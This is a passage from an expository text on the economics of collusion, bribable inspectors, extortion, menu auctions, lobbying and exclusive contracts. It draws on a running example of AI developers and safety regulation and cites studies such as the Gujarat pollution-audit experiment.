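An honest participant's guarantee is an average over his own possible types, so it fails if somebody else learns his type before reporting. Suppose resident 1 values the park at 20 and discovers that resident 2 values it at 8. If resident 1 also claims 8, he still gets the park and gains 1 through the payments, while resident 2, who is honest, gets 1.5 instead of 2.5. If resident 1 didn't know resident 2's value, the same lie would cost him 2 on average.

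The guarantees therefore do not contradict the theorems on bribery. Schummer's theorem covers rules under which honesty is best whatever the others report, and Mihalák and colleagues call a mechanism collusion-proof only if no coalition can gain at any combination of types. Safronov requires only that no coalition gains on average, given the probabilities of the honest participants' types. His mechanism fails the stricter test, as resident 1's lie shows. Green and Laffont's impossibility result is also limited to dominant-strategy mechanisms. Deckelbaum and Micali (2016), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, add that it applies only when people report just their own valuations, and that Jing Chen and Silvio Micali avoided it by allowing slightly richer reports.

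Types must also be independent. If they are not, a colluder's own type gives information about an honest participant's type, and the pairwise payments no longer average out. Csóka notes that the exact version of the mechanism fails under even small departures from independence.

Values must be private too, meaning that a participant's payoff depends only on his own type and actions and on decisions that everyone can see. The three developers do not meet this condition, because if one secretly neglects care, each of the others loses 3. No report reveals the neglect, so no payment compensates them for it. Csóka allows one participant's action to affect others directly if a contract can refer to the effect, even when the action itself stays hidden. A contract between developers could therefore cover a confirmed accident but not a shortcut in testing that nobody has noticed.

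Participants also have to commit before they know their types. In the three-person project, someone who values it at −6 expects to lose 2.50 by taking part honestly, while someone who values it at 10 expects to gain 8.50. The average is the promised 3, but a person who already knew his value was −6 might prefer to stay out. Safronov's main results impose no participation constraint, and he can satisfy one only under additional assumptions.

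These mechanisms maximise a total that covers only the participants. If the three developers could include high prices among the possible decisions, the mechanism would select both high prices and safety, at the public's expense, and no coalition of developers would have a reason to disrupt this arrangement.

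## Inspectors who can be bribed

A developer that secretly neglects care does not reveal this in its own reports, so a regulator who wants to fine neglect has to send someone to look. Economists call this person a supervisor, meaning someone the principal hires to observe a participant and report back. Auditors, factory inspectors and middle managers do this work, as would outside evaluators placed inside AI companies. In the running example the fine is 2, so a developer whose neglect is found would pay the inspector up to 2 to keep quiet. Much of the research on such payments builds on a model the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986.

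### The price of silence

Tirole's model has a principal, a supervisor and a supervised party, here a supplier. The supplier's output equals its productivity plus its effort. The principal sees only the output, so she cannot tell a productive supplier making little effort from an unproductive one working hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the supplier's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. The proof is hard information, meaning that he can hide it but not forge it. When he says he found nothing, the principal doesn't know whether to believe him.

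Suppose each unit of output is worth 6 to the principal, the supplier's productivity is either 4 or 6, and an effort of e costs the supplier e²/2. If the principal knew the productivity, she would ask for an effort of 6 in either case and pay 18 to cover its cost. Since she doesn't know it, she has to offer 18 for an output of 10, which the less productive supplier can make with an effort of 6. The more productive supplier can make the same amount with an effort of only 4, which costs it 8, so it keeps 10 as an information rent. It would lose this rent if the supervisor proved its productivity, so the supervisor's silence is worth 10 to the supplier.

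The principal must therefore pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as he could get for hiding it, a condition called the coalition constraint. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) describes a 1992 version by Tirole, which assumes that part of every bribe is lost, for example in disguising it. If a fraction k of each bribe reaches the supervisor and his silence is worth D to the supplier, the reward must be at least k × D. With D = 10 and half of any bribe lost, the supplier can offer at most 10 and the supervisor receives at most 5, so a reward of 5 is enough. The principal then pays 5 to avoid leaving the supplier 10. If nothing is lost, she has to pay the full 10 and gains nothing from the supervisor's work.

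In the 1986 model, bribes involve no such waste, and the cost of preventing them comes from the supervisor's dislike of risk. A supervisor who cared only about his average income would accept a lower salary in exchange for a chance at rewards, so the rewards would cost the principal nothing on average. One who dislikes risk wants extra pay to make up for the uncertainty. The 1992 version instead keeps the principal from offsetting the rewards with a lower salary by assuming that the supervisor's pay can never fall below zero.

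### Lowering the stake

The principal can also make the supervisor's silence less valuable. Suppose she asks the less productive supplier for an effort of 5 instead of 6, and pays 12.50 for it. The more productive supplier can now make the same output with an effort of 3, at a cost of 4.50, so its rent falls from 10 to 8 and the supervisor's reward can fall from 5 to 4. But the principal loses a unit of output worth 6 to her, which would have cost the less productive supplier 5.50 to make.

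The best compromise depends on how often the supervisor finds proof. In the table, the two levels of productivity are equally likely, and the supervisor finds proof of high productivity half the time. Profits are calculated before subtracting his basic salary.

| Source of information | Effort asked of the less productive supplier | Value of silence, or rent | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
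| Principal knows the productivity | 6 | None | 48 |
| Honest supervisor | 5 | 8 | 45.75 |
| Corruptible supervisor, half of any bribe lost | 4.5 | 7 | 44.81 |
| No supervisor | 4 | 6 | 44 |

The threat of bribery thus makes the principal pay the rewards and also ask too little of a supplier that has nothing to hide.

In safety inspections, the stake is the fine, which a regulator has less freedom to lower. A developer gains 1 by neglecting care. If the inspector always discovered neglect, any fine above 1 would deter it, and a smaller fine would be easier to protect from bribery. If he discovers it only half the time, the fine has to be at least 2.

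### Reports that the supervisor can make up

Inspectors can often invent findings as well as hide them. Baliga cites Melville Dalton's 1959 study of an industrial plant where the solution in the vats was about three times as strong as it should have been. The chemists took samples every day and reported that everything met the laboratory's ideal, using a method known as "graphite analysis", presumably after their pencils. Economists call information soft if people can report it falsely at will.

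The simple reward scheme fails when information is soft, because a supervisor who has found nothing can still claim to have found something and collect 5. Baliga's solution is to ask the supplier too. Suppose a supplier can deliver one item at a cost of either 20 or 30, the supervisor sometimes learns that the cost is 20, and the supplier knows whether the supervisor has learned it. The two report separately, and the principal pays them as follows if the supplier delivers.

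| Reports | Supplier receives | Supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a low cost | 20 | 5 |
| Both report no finding | 30 | 0 |
| The reports differ | 0 | 0 |

If the supervisor has discovered a low cost, the supplier would gain 10 if both reported no finding. But the supervisor would want at least 5 to agree, and because half of any bribe is lost, the supplier would have to spend its entire gain to pay him. If the supervisor has found nothing, he would gain 5 if both reported a low cost. But the supplier would then lose 10, which is more than the supervisor could pay it from his gain. The principal therefore pays no more than she would for hard information.

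The principal pays nobody when the reports differ, so she could be tempted to bribe the supplier or the supervisor to disagree. Baliga deals with this by making her forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ. The payments in the table create another weakness. If the supplier always reports no finding, the supervisor gets nothing whatever he reports, so he may as well agree. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both to report no finding, and the supplier can reach it without paying a bribe.

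Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, ask whether soft information is still useful when none of the bribe is lost in the transfer. It is useless if the supervisor knows the supplier's exact cost, because the two can then agree on whichever reports bring in the most money, and the principal does no better than by dealing with the supplier alone. If the supervisor has only imperfect information about the cost, he doesn't know how much the supplier can afford to pay him. He may demand so much that the two give up part of what they could have gained together, and the principal can exploit this. Private information hinders side contracts between bidders in the same way.

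A better-informed supervisor is therefore not always more useful. He is no help if he knows either nothing or everything, and the best accuracy is somewhere in between. In a model with two possible costs and two possible clues, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also find that the principal can do just as well by dealing only with the supervisor and letting him hire the supplier. They note that Gorkem Celik found that contracting with both directly could be strictly better, under the assumption that the supervisor learns which group of types the supplier belongs to.

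### Extortion

A supervisor who can hide evidence against a worker can often hide evidence in her favor too. Suppose the worker gets a bonus of 10 if her supervisor confirms that she worked hard, and hard work costs her 6. The supervisor has the proof but threatens to hide it unless she pays him 5. If she pays, she ends up with 10 − 5 − 6 = −1, so she won't work hard if she expects the threat. If he always takes half, the employer must raise the bonus to 12 for her to break even.

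Bribery takes money from a worker who shirked, so it acts as a kind of penalty, whereas extortion takes money from a worker who did what the employer wanted. Fahad Khalil and colleagues compared the two in 2010, and *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) summarises their work. Both weaken incentives, but extortion is the more serious problem, and the employer may do best to allow some bribery because this leaves less room for extortion. The remedies can also conflict. If the employer pays the supervisor for good news about the worker, the supervisor loses money by carrying out an extortion threat, but the payment also gives the two of them another reason to forge good news if they can do so together.

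The supervised party can make threats too. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, let either side commit to a damaging report if the other refuses the side contract. They have in mind people who meet in many other transactions and have a reputation for keeping their word. In their model, the supervisor receives an imperfect signal of the supplier's cost, which the supplier also sees.

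In most earlier models of supervision with private information, refusing a side deal leads back to honest play, and the colluders' relative bargaining power doesn't affect the principal. It matters a great deal once threats are possible. A supplier with more bargaining power than the supervisor can then take all of the supervisor's gains, because it knows everything he knows. The supervisor signs whatever the supplier wants, so the principal gains nothing by hiring him. For a principal buying a single indivisible item, Mookherjee and Tsumagari give conditions under which a supervisor with more bargaining power than the supplier is worth hiring, and under which the principal does better as the supervisor's bargaining power increases.

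It is unclear how far this conclusion extends. Mookherjee and Tsumagari point out that in the model of Khalil and colleagues, a supervisor with good enough information remains useful even if the worker has all the bargaining power. That model concerns hidden effort, while Mookherjee and Tsumagari's concerns hidden costs. Both still imply that a strong supervised party makes extortion more expensive for the principal. This is a reason not to let firms choose their own inspectors, since a firm that can pick from many inspectors can play them off against each other.

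Threats can also replace bribes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study people who threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to have reported them. If the principal intervenes after every complaint, her response exposes the informant. She may therefore have to respond less predictably, even though a predictable response would deter better if nobody feared retaliation.

### Bribes that correct mistakes

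Che and colleagues find that tolerating some bribery can save money when even an honest supervisor can be wrong. Their model has an employer, a supervisor and two workers. The project always succeeds if both workers make an effort and may succeed if one shirks. The supervisor then assesses each worker. With a certain probability he gets both assessments right. Otherwise, each of the four possible combinations of assessments is equally likely. He can change a worker's assessment only with that worker's help.

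Under the best collusion-proof contract, a worker on a successful project gets a wage for a good assessment and nothing for a bad one, and the supervisor receives the wage the worker loses. Nobody gains by changing an assessment. But a hard-working worker whom the supervisor misjudges is paid nothing, so the wage has to be high enough to make up for that risk.

The alternative is to pay the supervisor nothing and let him take bribes. If he finds that both workers shirked, the employer still pays both in full, because each had reason to work if he expected the other to, so the finding is most likely a mistake. If only one worker gets a bad assessment, he can offer the supervisor part of his wage to change it. This lets a worker who worked hard but was wrongly assessed keep the rest of his wage, but a real shirker can do the same.

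The following figures apply their formulas to two workers who care only about their average income. Effort costs each of them 10, a project with one shirker succeeds half the time, and a worker who pays a bribe keeps half of his wage.

| Chance that the supervisor is reliably right | Total pay if the employer ignores him | Total pay under the collusion-proof contract | Total pay if the employer tolerates bribes |
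|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| 30% | 40 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| 60% | 40 | 28.6 | 32 |

Tolerating bribes is cheapest only in the middle row, and the advantage disappears if there is just one worker. Che and colleagues say it is still better to make supervision more accurate where possible. The employer in their model cares only about the project and the wage bill, but a safety inspector who took a bribe to change a correct finding could cause harm that appears in neither.

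### More supervisors, or supervisors who know less

A principal who distrusts one supervisor can hire two. Suppose silence is worth 10 to a supplier, half of any bribe is lost, and both supervisors hold the proof. The principal offers a single reward of 2.50, which goes to whoever reports, or to one of them at random if both do. To silence both, the supplier must bribe each with 5 to make up for the 2.50 that each could earn by reporting alone, and this uses up the whole 10. The principal pays half of what she would have to pay one supervisor.

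The saving depends on the two inspectors acting separately. If they collude, they have only one reward of 2.50 to lose between them, so the supplier can pay them a bribe of 5 instead and keep the other 5. A reward of 2.50 is also too small whenever only one inspector has found the proof. Baliga speculates that collusion in organisations may become harder to arrange as more people share the information, but this is not a result of the model.

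In 1999, Laffont and Martimort proposed dividing the information about a firm between two regulators who do not cooperate, so that neither can be sure how large a bribe the firm would pay. Suppose a regulator's silence is worth either 4 or 10 to the firm, with equal chances, depending on something only the other regulator can see. If he asks for 4, he always gets it and keeps 2 after half the bribe is lost. If he asks for 10, he gets it half the time and keeps 2.50 on average. He therefore asks for 10, and the firm refuses when his silence is worth only 4. He then has no bribe to lose, so even a tiny reward is enough to make him report. If the two regulators share their information, though, each can ask for exactly what the firm will pay.

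*Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2011) deters bribery by making it risky for a worker to negotiate a deal with his supervisor. By showing an interest in a deal, the worker may reveal that he is more productive than the supervisor had thought. The principal gives the supervisor the authority to act on what he learns and promises, if he reports it, to compensate him for any loss from breaking the deal. The worker foresees this and never opens negotiations, so the principal never has to pay. Felli and Hortala-Vallve think this may help to explain why middle managers with power over their staff collude with them less than those in a bureaucracy who only pass information upwards. The remedy doesn't work if the supervisor already knows everything about the worker, because an offer then reveals nothing new.

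### Pay that the briber cannot see

When nobody has private information, the principal can create some. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) proposes varying inspectors' pay at random and keeping each inspector's pay secret from the people he inspects. In the paper's model, the inspector sees everything, but the principal has some chance of discovering a false report, in which case the inspector loses his job.

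In the developers' example, neglecting care is worth 1 to a developer, and the fine is 2. Suppose the regulator discovers one false report in four, and an inspector earns 4 more than he could elsewhere. A false report costs him 1 on average in lost pay, so he won't accept a bribe of less than 1, which is all the developer gains by neglecting care. If every inspector earns the same, the regulator cannot reduce the extra pay below 4 without making it profitable for developers to neglect care and bribe the inspector.

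Suppose that half of the inspectors earn 4 extra, the other half earn nothing extra, and developers cannot tell which is which. A very small bribe works only on the second half, so a developer that offers one pays the fine half the time. This costs it 1 on average, exactly what it gained from neglect. A bribe of 1 works on everyone but costs just as much. Either way, the developer gains nothing overall, and the average extra pay has fallen from 4 to 2. With a suitable range of extra pay between 0 and 4, the average can fall to about 1.23. In an earlier version of the paper, Ortner and Chassang (2017) also put the saving at more than 50 per cent under plausible assumptions.

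The scheme can backfire if inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking a bribe. Suppose a developer offers a bribe of 1, and an inspector who accepts it loses 0.60 on average, for a net gain of 0.40. Suppose also that 16 per cent of inspectors would accept for that gain, 36 per cent for a gain of 0.60, and 4 per cent for a gain of 0.20. If the regulator varies the pay so that half of the inspectors would lose 0.40 on average and half would lose 0.80, the share who accept rises from 16 per cent to 20 per cent, the average of 36 and 4, because the lower pay leads more inspectors to accept than the higher pay deters. A regulator rarely knows enough about its inspectors to rule this out.

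Ortner and Chassang's results depend on the inspector being unable to prove what he earns, but an inspector with low pay has an incentive to show a developer his payslip. Mookherjee and Tsumagari leave secret pay out of their model because public bodies commonly have to publish the contracts they sign. The principal must also be able to commit to paying some inspectors well, although she would save money by secretly paying all of them badly.

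Even judging whether a scheme works is hard, because fewer reports of crime may mean either less crime or more bribery. Ortner and Chassang show that comparing total reports under two schemes can therefore mislead. They propose instead comparing inspectors on different pay within a single scheme that randomises pay. If a small shift towards certain pay levels goes with more reports of crime, other things being equal, the shift is an improvement.

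### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on corruptible inspectors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants that might pollute heavily had been required to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

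Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants in the study that gave a figure paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit of most plants would have cost. Auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants didn't need to bribe them in the usual sense, because an auditor who wanted to keep a customer already had a reason to please it.

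The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. In each region, Duflo and colleagues chose half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
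- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched these checks.

Towards the end of the second year, the same agencies checked a random sample of plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. There, 29 per cent of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better auditors.

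About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. Without those penalties, better reports might not have reduced pollution.

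The experiment cannot isolate the effect of any of the four parts, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself in the second year, but it does not come from random assignment. Mookherjee and Tsumagari see the results as support for their view that plants should not choose their own auditors. But the unannounced checks or the higher fees could have produced the same results even if plants had still chosen their own.

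A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the effect of how auditors are appointed alone. Mookherjee and Tsumagari cite a study by Silvia Vanutelli of the reform, which began in 2011 and had auditors of town budgets drawn at random instead of chosen by the mayor. Towns collected more property tax, ran larger surpluses and paid off more debt, and the effects were significantly larger where earlier investigations had indicated a high risk of corruption.

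## Harm to people outside the mechanism

The new audit system in Gujarat reduced pollution because it served a regulator that wanted less of it. A cartel could use the same methods to catch members selling below the agreed price, by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and repeating some of their checks. Methods that protect a mechanism from bribery and collusion serve whatever goal the principal has, and sometimes protect the other participants as well. People outside the mechanism benefit only if the principal counts their losses.

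### Whose payoff the principal counts

In the running example, a principal who counts only the three developers prefers safety with high prices to safety alone, by 21 to 15. The public gets 8 from safety with high prices and 18 from safety alone, so a principal who gives the public's payoff the same weight as the developers' prefers safety alone, by 33 to 29. If the public's payoff has weight w, safety alone is better when 15 + 18w > 21 + 8w, that is, when w is above 0.6.

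Che and Kim's method of selling the firm works for either principal. It gives the participants the decision's value to the principal minus a fixed sum. Suppose the principal is a government that counts the public's payoff as its own, and the fixed sum is 18. The developers then receive nothing if they choose safety alone, and they pay 10 if they add high prices. High prices are worth only 6 to them, so they choose safety alone.

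Suppose the principal is instead the developers' own trade association, which doesn't value the public's payoff but can enforce whatever the developers decide. Nobody charges them the 10, so they choose both agreements. No coalition of developers has a reason to overturn that choice, so this mechanism is as collusion-proof as the government's.

Che and Kim let the principal's value depend on the decision in any way, so it can include harm to outsiders. They add that the method also works, under a weaker standard of collusion-proofness, for a government that counts the participants' own welfare. But a government can charge for a harm only if it can see the decision that causes it. If the mechanism covers only safety and the developers raise prices through a private understanding, the calculation leaves out the harm of 10.

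### Bidding for a decision

Even a principal who cares about the public may act against its interests if others pay her to. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies a decision-maker whom several parties try to influence with money. Each party submits a menu listing what it will pay for each possible decision. The decision-maker picks the decision that leaves her best off, counting the payments and any cost to herself, and collects what each party offered for it. The model assumes that the parties know each other's values. It fits lobbying and bribery, as well as construction firms bidding for different parts of a project.

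In one example, two bidders compete for an item in two parts. Bidder A values the first part at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8. Bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. Giving the first part to A and the second to B yields the highest total value, 12. But if each bidder offers 7 for the whole and nothing for the parts, A gets everything and the total value is only 8. Neither can gain by bidding for a single part, because the other isn't bidding for the part that would be left over.

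Bernheim and Whinston single out truthful menus, in which a bidder's offers for different decisions differ by exactly as much as his values do, except that no offer falls below zero. In the example, A would offer 1 for the first part, nothing for the second and 3 for the whole, and B would offer 1, 2 and 3. The seller can get 3 by splitting the item or by selling it whole. She splits it, so A gains 5 and B gains 4.

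Whatever his rivals offer, at least one of a bidder's best replies is a truthful menu, so he gives up nothing by using one. When every menu is truthful, moving to a decision with a higher total value raises the total offered by at least as much. The decision-maker therefore chooses the decision with the highest joint payoff for herself and the bidders. These equilibria are also coalition-proof, and any coalition-proof equilibrium gives the bidders payoffs they could also get in a truthful one. Martimort and Stole stress that menu auctions have many other equilibria, so the prediction relies on bidders finding truthful menus natural or being able to talk beforehand.

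The joint payoff includes only the bidders' payoffs. Another example from Bernheim and Whinston, with three parties and three possible decisions, shows how much leaving others out matters.

| Decision | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| East | 16 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

If all three bid, the decision-maker chooses North. Party 3 pays 9 for it and ends up with 1, while parties 1 and 2 together keep 17 of their 20.

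Now suppose party 3 cannot bid. Parties 1 and 2 both prefer East, so they get it without paying anything, and party 3 gets nothing. The total falls by 1, but no bidder or group of bidders has any reason to object. The decision-maker also loses the 12 she collected when all three were bidding. An official who sells decisions therefore earns more when the bidders disagree.

Some parties give up less than others to reward an official equally well, for example because they can offer her a job. Bernheim and Whinston show that the official then maximises a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs, with more weight on those who give up less to reward her. A group that can offer her nothing has no weight unless she cares about it for some other reason.

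Competitors can also use a common agent to coordinate without agreeing with each other. Suppose several manufacturers hire the same sales agent, who pays for the marketing and gets a commission equal to each product's price minus its production cost. Because he earns the whole margin on all their products, he chooses the marketing that maximises the manufacturers' total profit. Competition between agents returns the profit to the manufacturers as fees. The manufacturers still set their prices separately, but the marketing is exactly what a cartel would choose.

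### Lobbies and the people who have none

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) applied the menu auction to trade policy. In its model, people with capital or skills tied to a particular industry may form a lobby, which offers the government contributions that depend on the tariffs the government sets. The government cares about both the contributions and the welfare of the whole population.

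Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, model a government that gives welfare a weight of β and contributions a weight of 1 − β. The government then chooses the policy that maximises β times everybody's welfare plus (1 − β) times the lobby members' welfare. Lobby members' welfare therefore has a total weight of 1, and everyone else's has a weight of β. If the three developers were the only lobby, this government would allow high prices whenever β was below 0.6, the same threshold as before.

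For a country too small to affect world prices, the model gives a formula for the tariff t on an industry's products, as a fraction of the world price:

t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α) × z/e

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby. The ratio of domestic output to imports is z, and e is the elasticity of import demand, which measures how strongly imports respond to price.

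Suppose half the population belongs to a lobby, the government gives welfare and contributions equal weight, and z/e is 1. An industry with a lobby gets a tariff of 50 per cent. An industry without one gets a tariff of minus 25 per cent, which is a subsidy for its foreign competitors, because lobby members want to buy its products cheaply and its owners have no lobby to oppose them.

Real governments seem to be much less responsive to contributions than in this example. Using 1983 data on American trade barriers other than tariffs, Goldberg and Maggi estimated β at about 0.98, which would reduce the 50 per cent tariff to about 1 per cent. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. They measured how much of an industry's trade the barriers covered, which is only a rough guide to how restrictive the barriers were. The economist Wilfred Ethier considers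 the tests of the model highly selective because they have not examined its prediction that industries without a lobby face subsidised imports. The evidence is therefore weakest on the effects on people whom the lobbies leave out.

Grossman and Helpman (2000) also summarise their work on free trade agreements in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*. They find that these agreements are most likely to win political support when they may be socially harmful. Suppose a country charges a tariff of 4 on a product that the cheapest foreign suppliers sell for 10, so the price at home is 14. Producers in a partner country have costs of 12 and cannot compete until an agreement exempts them from the tariff. If they can supply only part of the market, the price stays at 14 and they earn 2 on each unit. Home producers lose nothing, so they have no reason to lobby against the agreement, but the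 treasury loses 4 on each unit that the partner now supplies. An agreement that lowered the price at home would help consumers more but meet more resistance from home producers.

### Contracts that divide their victims

A party can also suffer from contracts that others sign even when it could sign one itself. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies a principal who offers separate contracts to several people, each of whom cares what the others sign. The principal's profit equals the parties' total surplus minus what each of the others could get by refusing. She can therefore gain by making refusal less attractive, even if this reduces total surplus.

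Segal finds that a principal tends to sign too many contracts when her contracts with others hurt someone who refuses to sign, and too few when they help that person. He judges "too many" and "too few" by the surplus of the contracting parties. He points out that this notion of efficiency loses its normative appeal if the contracts also affect people who take no part, such as final consumers.

A monopolist can use exclusive contracts to keep out a competitor. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, imagine 100 customers and a potential competitor who needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs. If the monopolist gets 86 customers to promise not to buy from anyone else, only 14 are left and the competitor stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no competitor, so he loses nothing by signing. All the customers may sign, although they would all be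 better off if nobody did.

Whether a monopolist can keep out a competitor by paying buyers to sign exclusive contracts depends on whether the buyers can talk to each other. Suppose there are three buyers and the competitor needs two of them. Competition would be worth 10 to each buyer, and without it the monopolist earns 7 from each. She offers each buyer 1 to sign. A buyer who expects the other two to sign will accept. But if the three can discuss the offer, they can agree to refuse and get 10 each, and no one or two of them would gain by breaking the agreement. All three signing is therefore an equilibrium, but it is not coalition-proof. To break the agreement with equal offers, the monopolist would have to pay each buyer at least 10, or 30 in total, to protect a profit of 21.

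Unequal offers are cheaper, as Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in a comment published in 2000. The monopolist can publicly offer slightly more than 10 to each of two buyers and nothing to the third. Each of the two signs regardless of what the other buyers do, which keeps the competitor out. The monopolist earns 21 from the three buyers and pays out just over 20. The third buyer loses 10 without compensation, and talking to the other two doesn't help him because they are slightly better off than they would be with competition.

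The third buyer could pay one of the two favoured buyers 1 to refuse the monopolist's offer. Two buyers would then be free, and the competitor would enter. The buyer who refused would get 11, and the third buyer would keep 9. To prevent this, the monopolist would have to offer each favoured buyer 20, far more than she can afford. Here a side contract protects the victims, and a rule that prevented buyers from coordinating would help the monopolist.

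If the monopolist can approach the buyers one at a time, she may have to pay them almost nothing. If the first buyer refuses, she can still make a small profit by paying the other two just over 10 each. His refusal would therefore not bring in the competitor, so he may as well sign for a token sum. If the second buyer then refuses, she will pay the third 10 to raise her profit from 7 to 21, so the second signs for a token sum too. The monopolist keeps nearly all of the 21, while the buyers together lose almost 30.

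These examples assume a competitor that cannot operate on a small scale and buyers who can see each other's offers. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston, agree that exclusive contracts normally cost a firm too much to be a profitable way to shut out a rival, and work only under limited conditions. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, find that paying some buyers at the expense of others fails if buyers cannot see each other's offers and make either of two plausible assumptions when they receive an unexpected offer: that the other offers have not changed, or that the seller has adjusted them to her own advantage.

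*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested the theory in the laboratory, varying whether the seller could make different offers to different buyers and whether the buyers could communicate. When the seller had to treat the buyers alike, communication made exclusion less likely and led to more generous offers. When she could treat them differently, communication led her to favour one buyer over another more often. Among buyers who could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could discriminate.

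This pattern is close to what coalition-proofness implies. Communication protects buyers when they all want the same thing, but not when the seller can give some of them a reason to want something else. An earlier version of the study, Landeo and Spier (2008), also reports significantly more exclusion when the seller's choices determined the buyers' payoffs than when the payoffs were fixed in advance, and less profitable exclusion when offers were secret. The finding on secret offers agrees with Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's later theory.

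### Paying to keep something from a rival

The monopolist in these examples pays people to sign. In other cases, a seller can collect money from people who receive nothing. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti studied this in 1996 for a seller with a single item whose buyers care who else gets it. Segal treats their setting as a special case of his model and mentions a nuclear weapon and a patent as examples of the item.

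Suppose three firms could use a patent. Whichever firm gets it gains 6, and each of the other two loses 4. The seller has no use for it. If she simply sells it, the buyer will pay up to 10, because it gains 6 and avoids the 4 it would lose if a rival bought the patent.

The patent owner can earn more by not selling the patent. She asks each firm for 4 and announces that if any firm refuses to pay, she will sell to one of its rivals. Each firm would lose 4 from such a sale, so each is willing to pay, and she collects 12 and keeps the patent. This follows Segal's general result that a principal who can make each contract depend on everybody's response picks the plan with the largest total surplus and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. Here a sale would create 6 and destroy 8, so the best plan is no sale.

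The firms would each save 4 if all of them refused to deal with her. But if she then offered one of them the patent for 5, that firm would gain 1 by accepting. Their refusal is therefore not self-enforcing, and they would need a binding contract to maintain it.

The outcome is efficient for the seller and the three firms, but that efficiency does not protect anyone else. If each firm loses only 2 when a rival buys the patent, a sale creates 6 in value and 4 in losses. The seller then does best by selling the patent for 8, and she would do so even if its use caused losses of 50 to people outside the negotiations.

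### Could outsiders pay to stop the harm?

An economist might say that the people a sale would harm should pay the seller not to sell. In a 1960 article, Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and legal rights are clear, the parties will agree on the outcome with the highest total value, whoever has the right at the start.

In the developers' example, high prices are worth 6 to the developers and cost the public 10. If the law gives the public a right to low prices, the developers would have to pay at least 10 to raise them, more than they would gain. If the developers have a right to set high prices together, the public can pay them between 6 and 10 not to. Prices are supposed to stay low in both cases, and the total is 33.

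The distribution is very different, though. The public gets 18 if it has a right to low prices and between 8 and 12 if it doesn't. Coase's argument is about the total, so it doesn't guarantee that outsiders will be as well off as they would have been without the threat of harm.

It also treats the public as a single negotiator. Suppose instead that 1,000 people each lose 0.01 from high prices. To raise 6, each would have to pay 0.006, which is less than their loss, but any one person would rather let the others pay.

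An organiser could try to solve this by cancelling the deal unless everybody pays, which would make each contribution essential. But if each person has a 1 per cent chance of missing the message, the chance that all 1,000 respond is about one in 23,000. If she instead allowed up to 20 missing contributions, a single payment would decide the outcome less than once in 500 times, and nobody would pay 0.006 for such a small chance of avoiding a loss of 0.01.

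Segal proves a general version of this result. His example of a small imperfection is an acceptance that gets lost in the mail. If the expected number of such failures keeps growing as the group grows, then in a very large group no individual's response affects the outcome, whatever contract the principal designs. Bernheim and Whinston's truthful equilibria avoid free riding, but in a model where the bidders all know each other's values and no offer gets lost.

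Giving the right to the public instead solves this problem but can make it hard for the developers to buy the right when they value it more. If high prices were worth 12 to the developers, it would be efficient for them to compensate the public for its loss of 10, but they would need the consent of 1,000 people, any of whom could hold out for more. A regulator or court that can negotiate for everybody, or set the compensation itself, avoids this problem if it counts the public's losses correctly. Even between two parties, bargaining can fail when each hides how much the deal is worth to them, as sometimes happens in Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller.

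Some outsiders can't negotiate at all because nobody knows yet that they will be harmed. If a company's system will produce a faked intimate picture of someone next year, neither the company nor that person knows it now, so neither knows whom to approach or what harm to put a price on.

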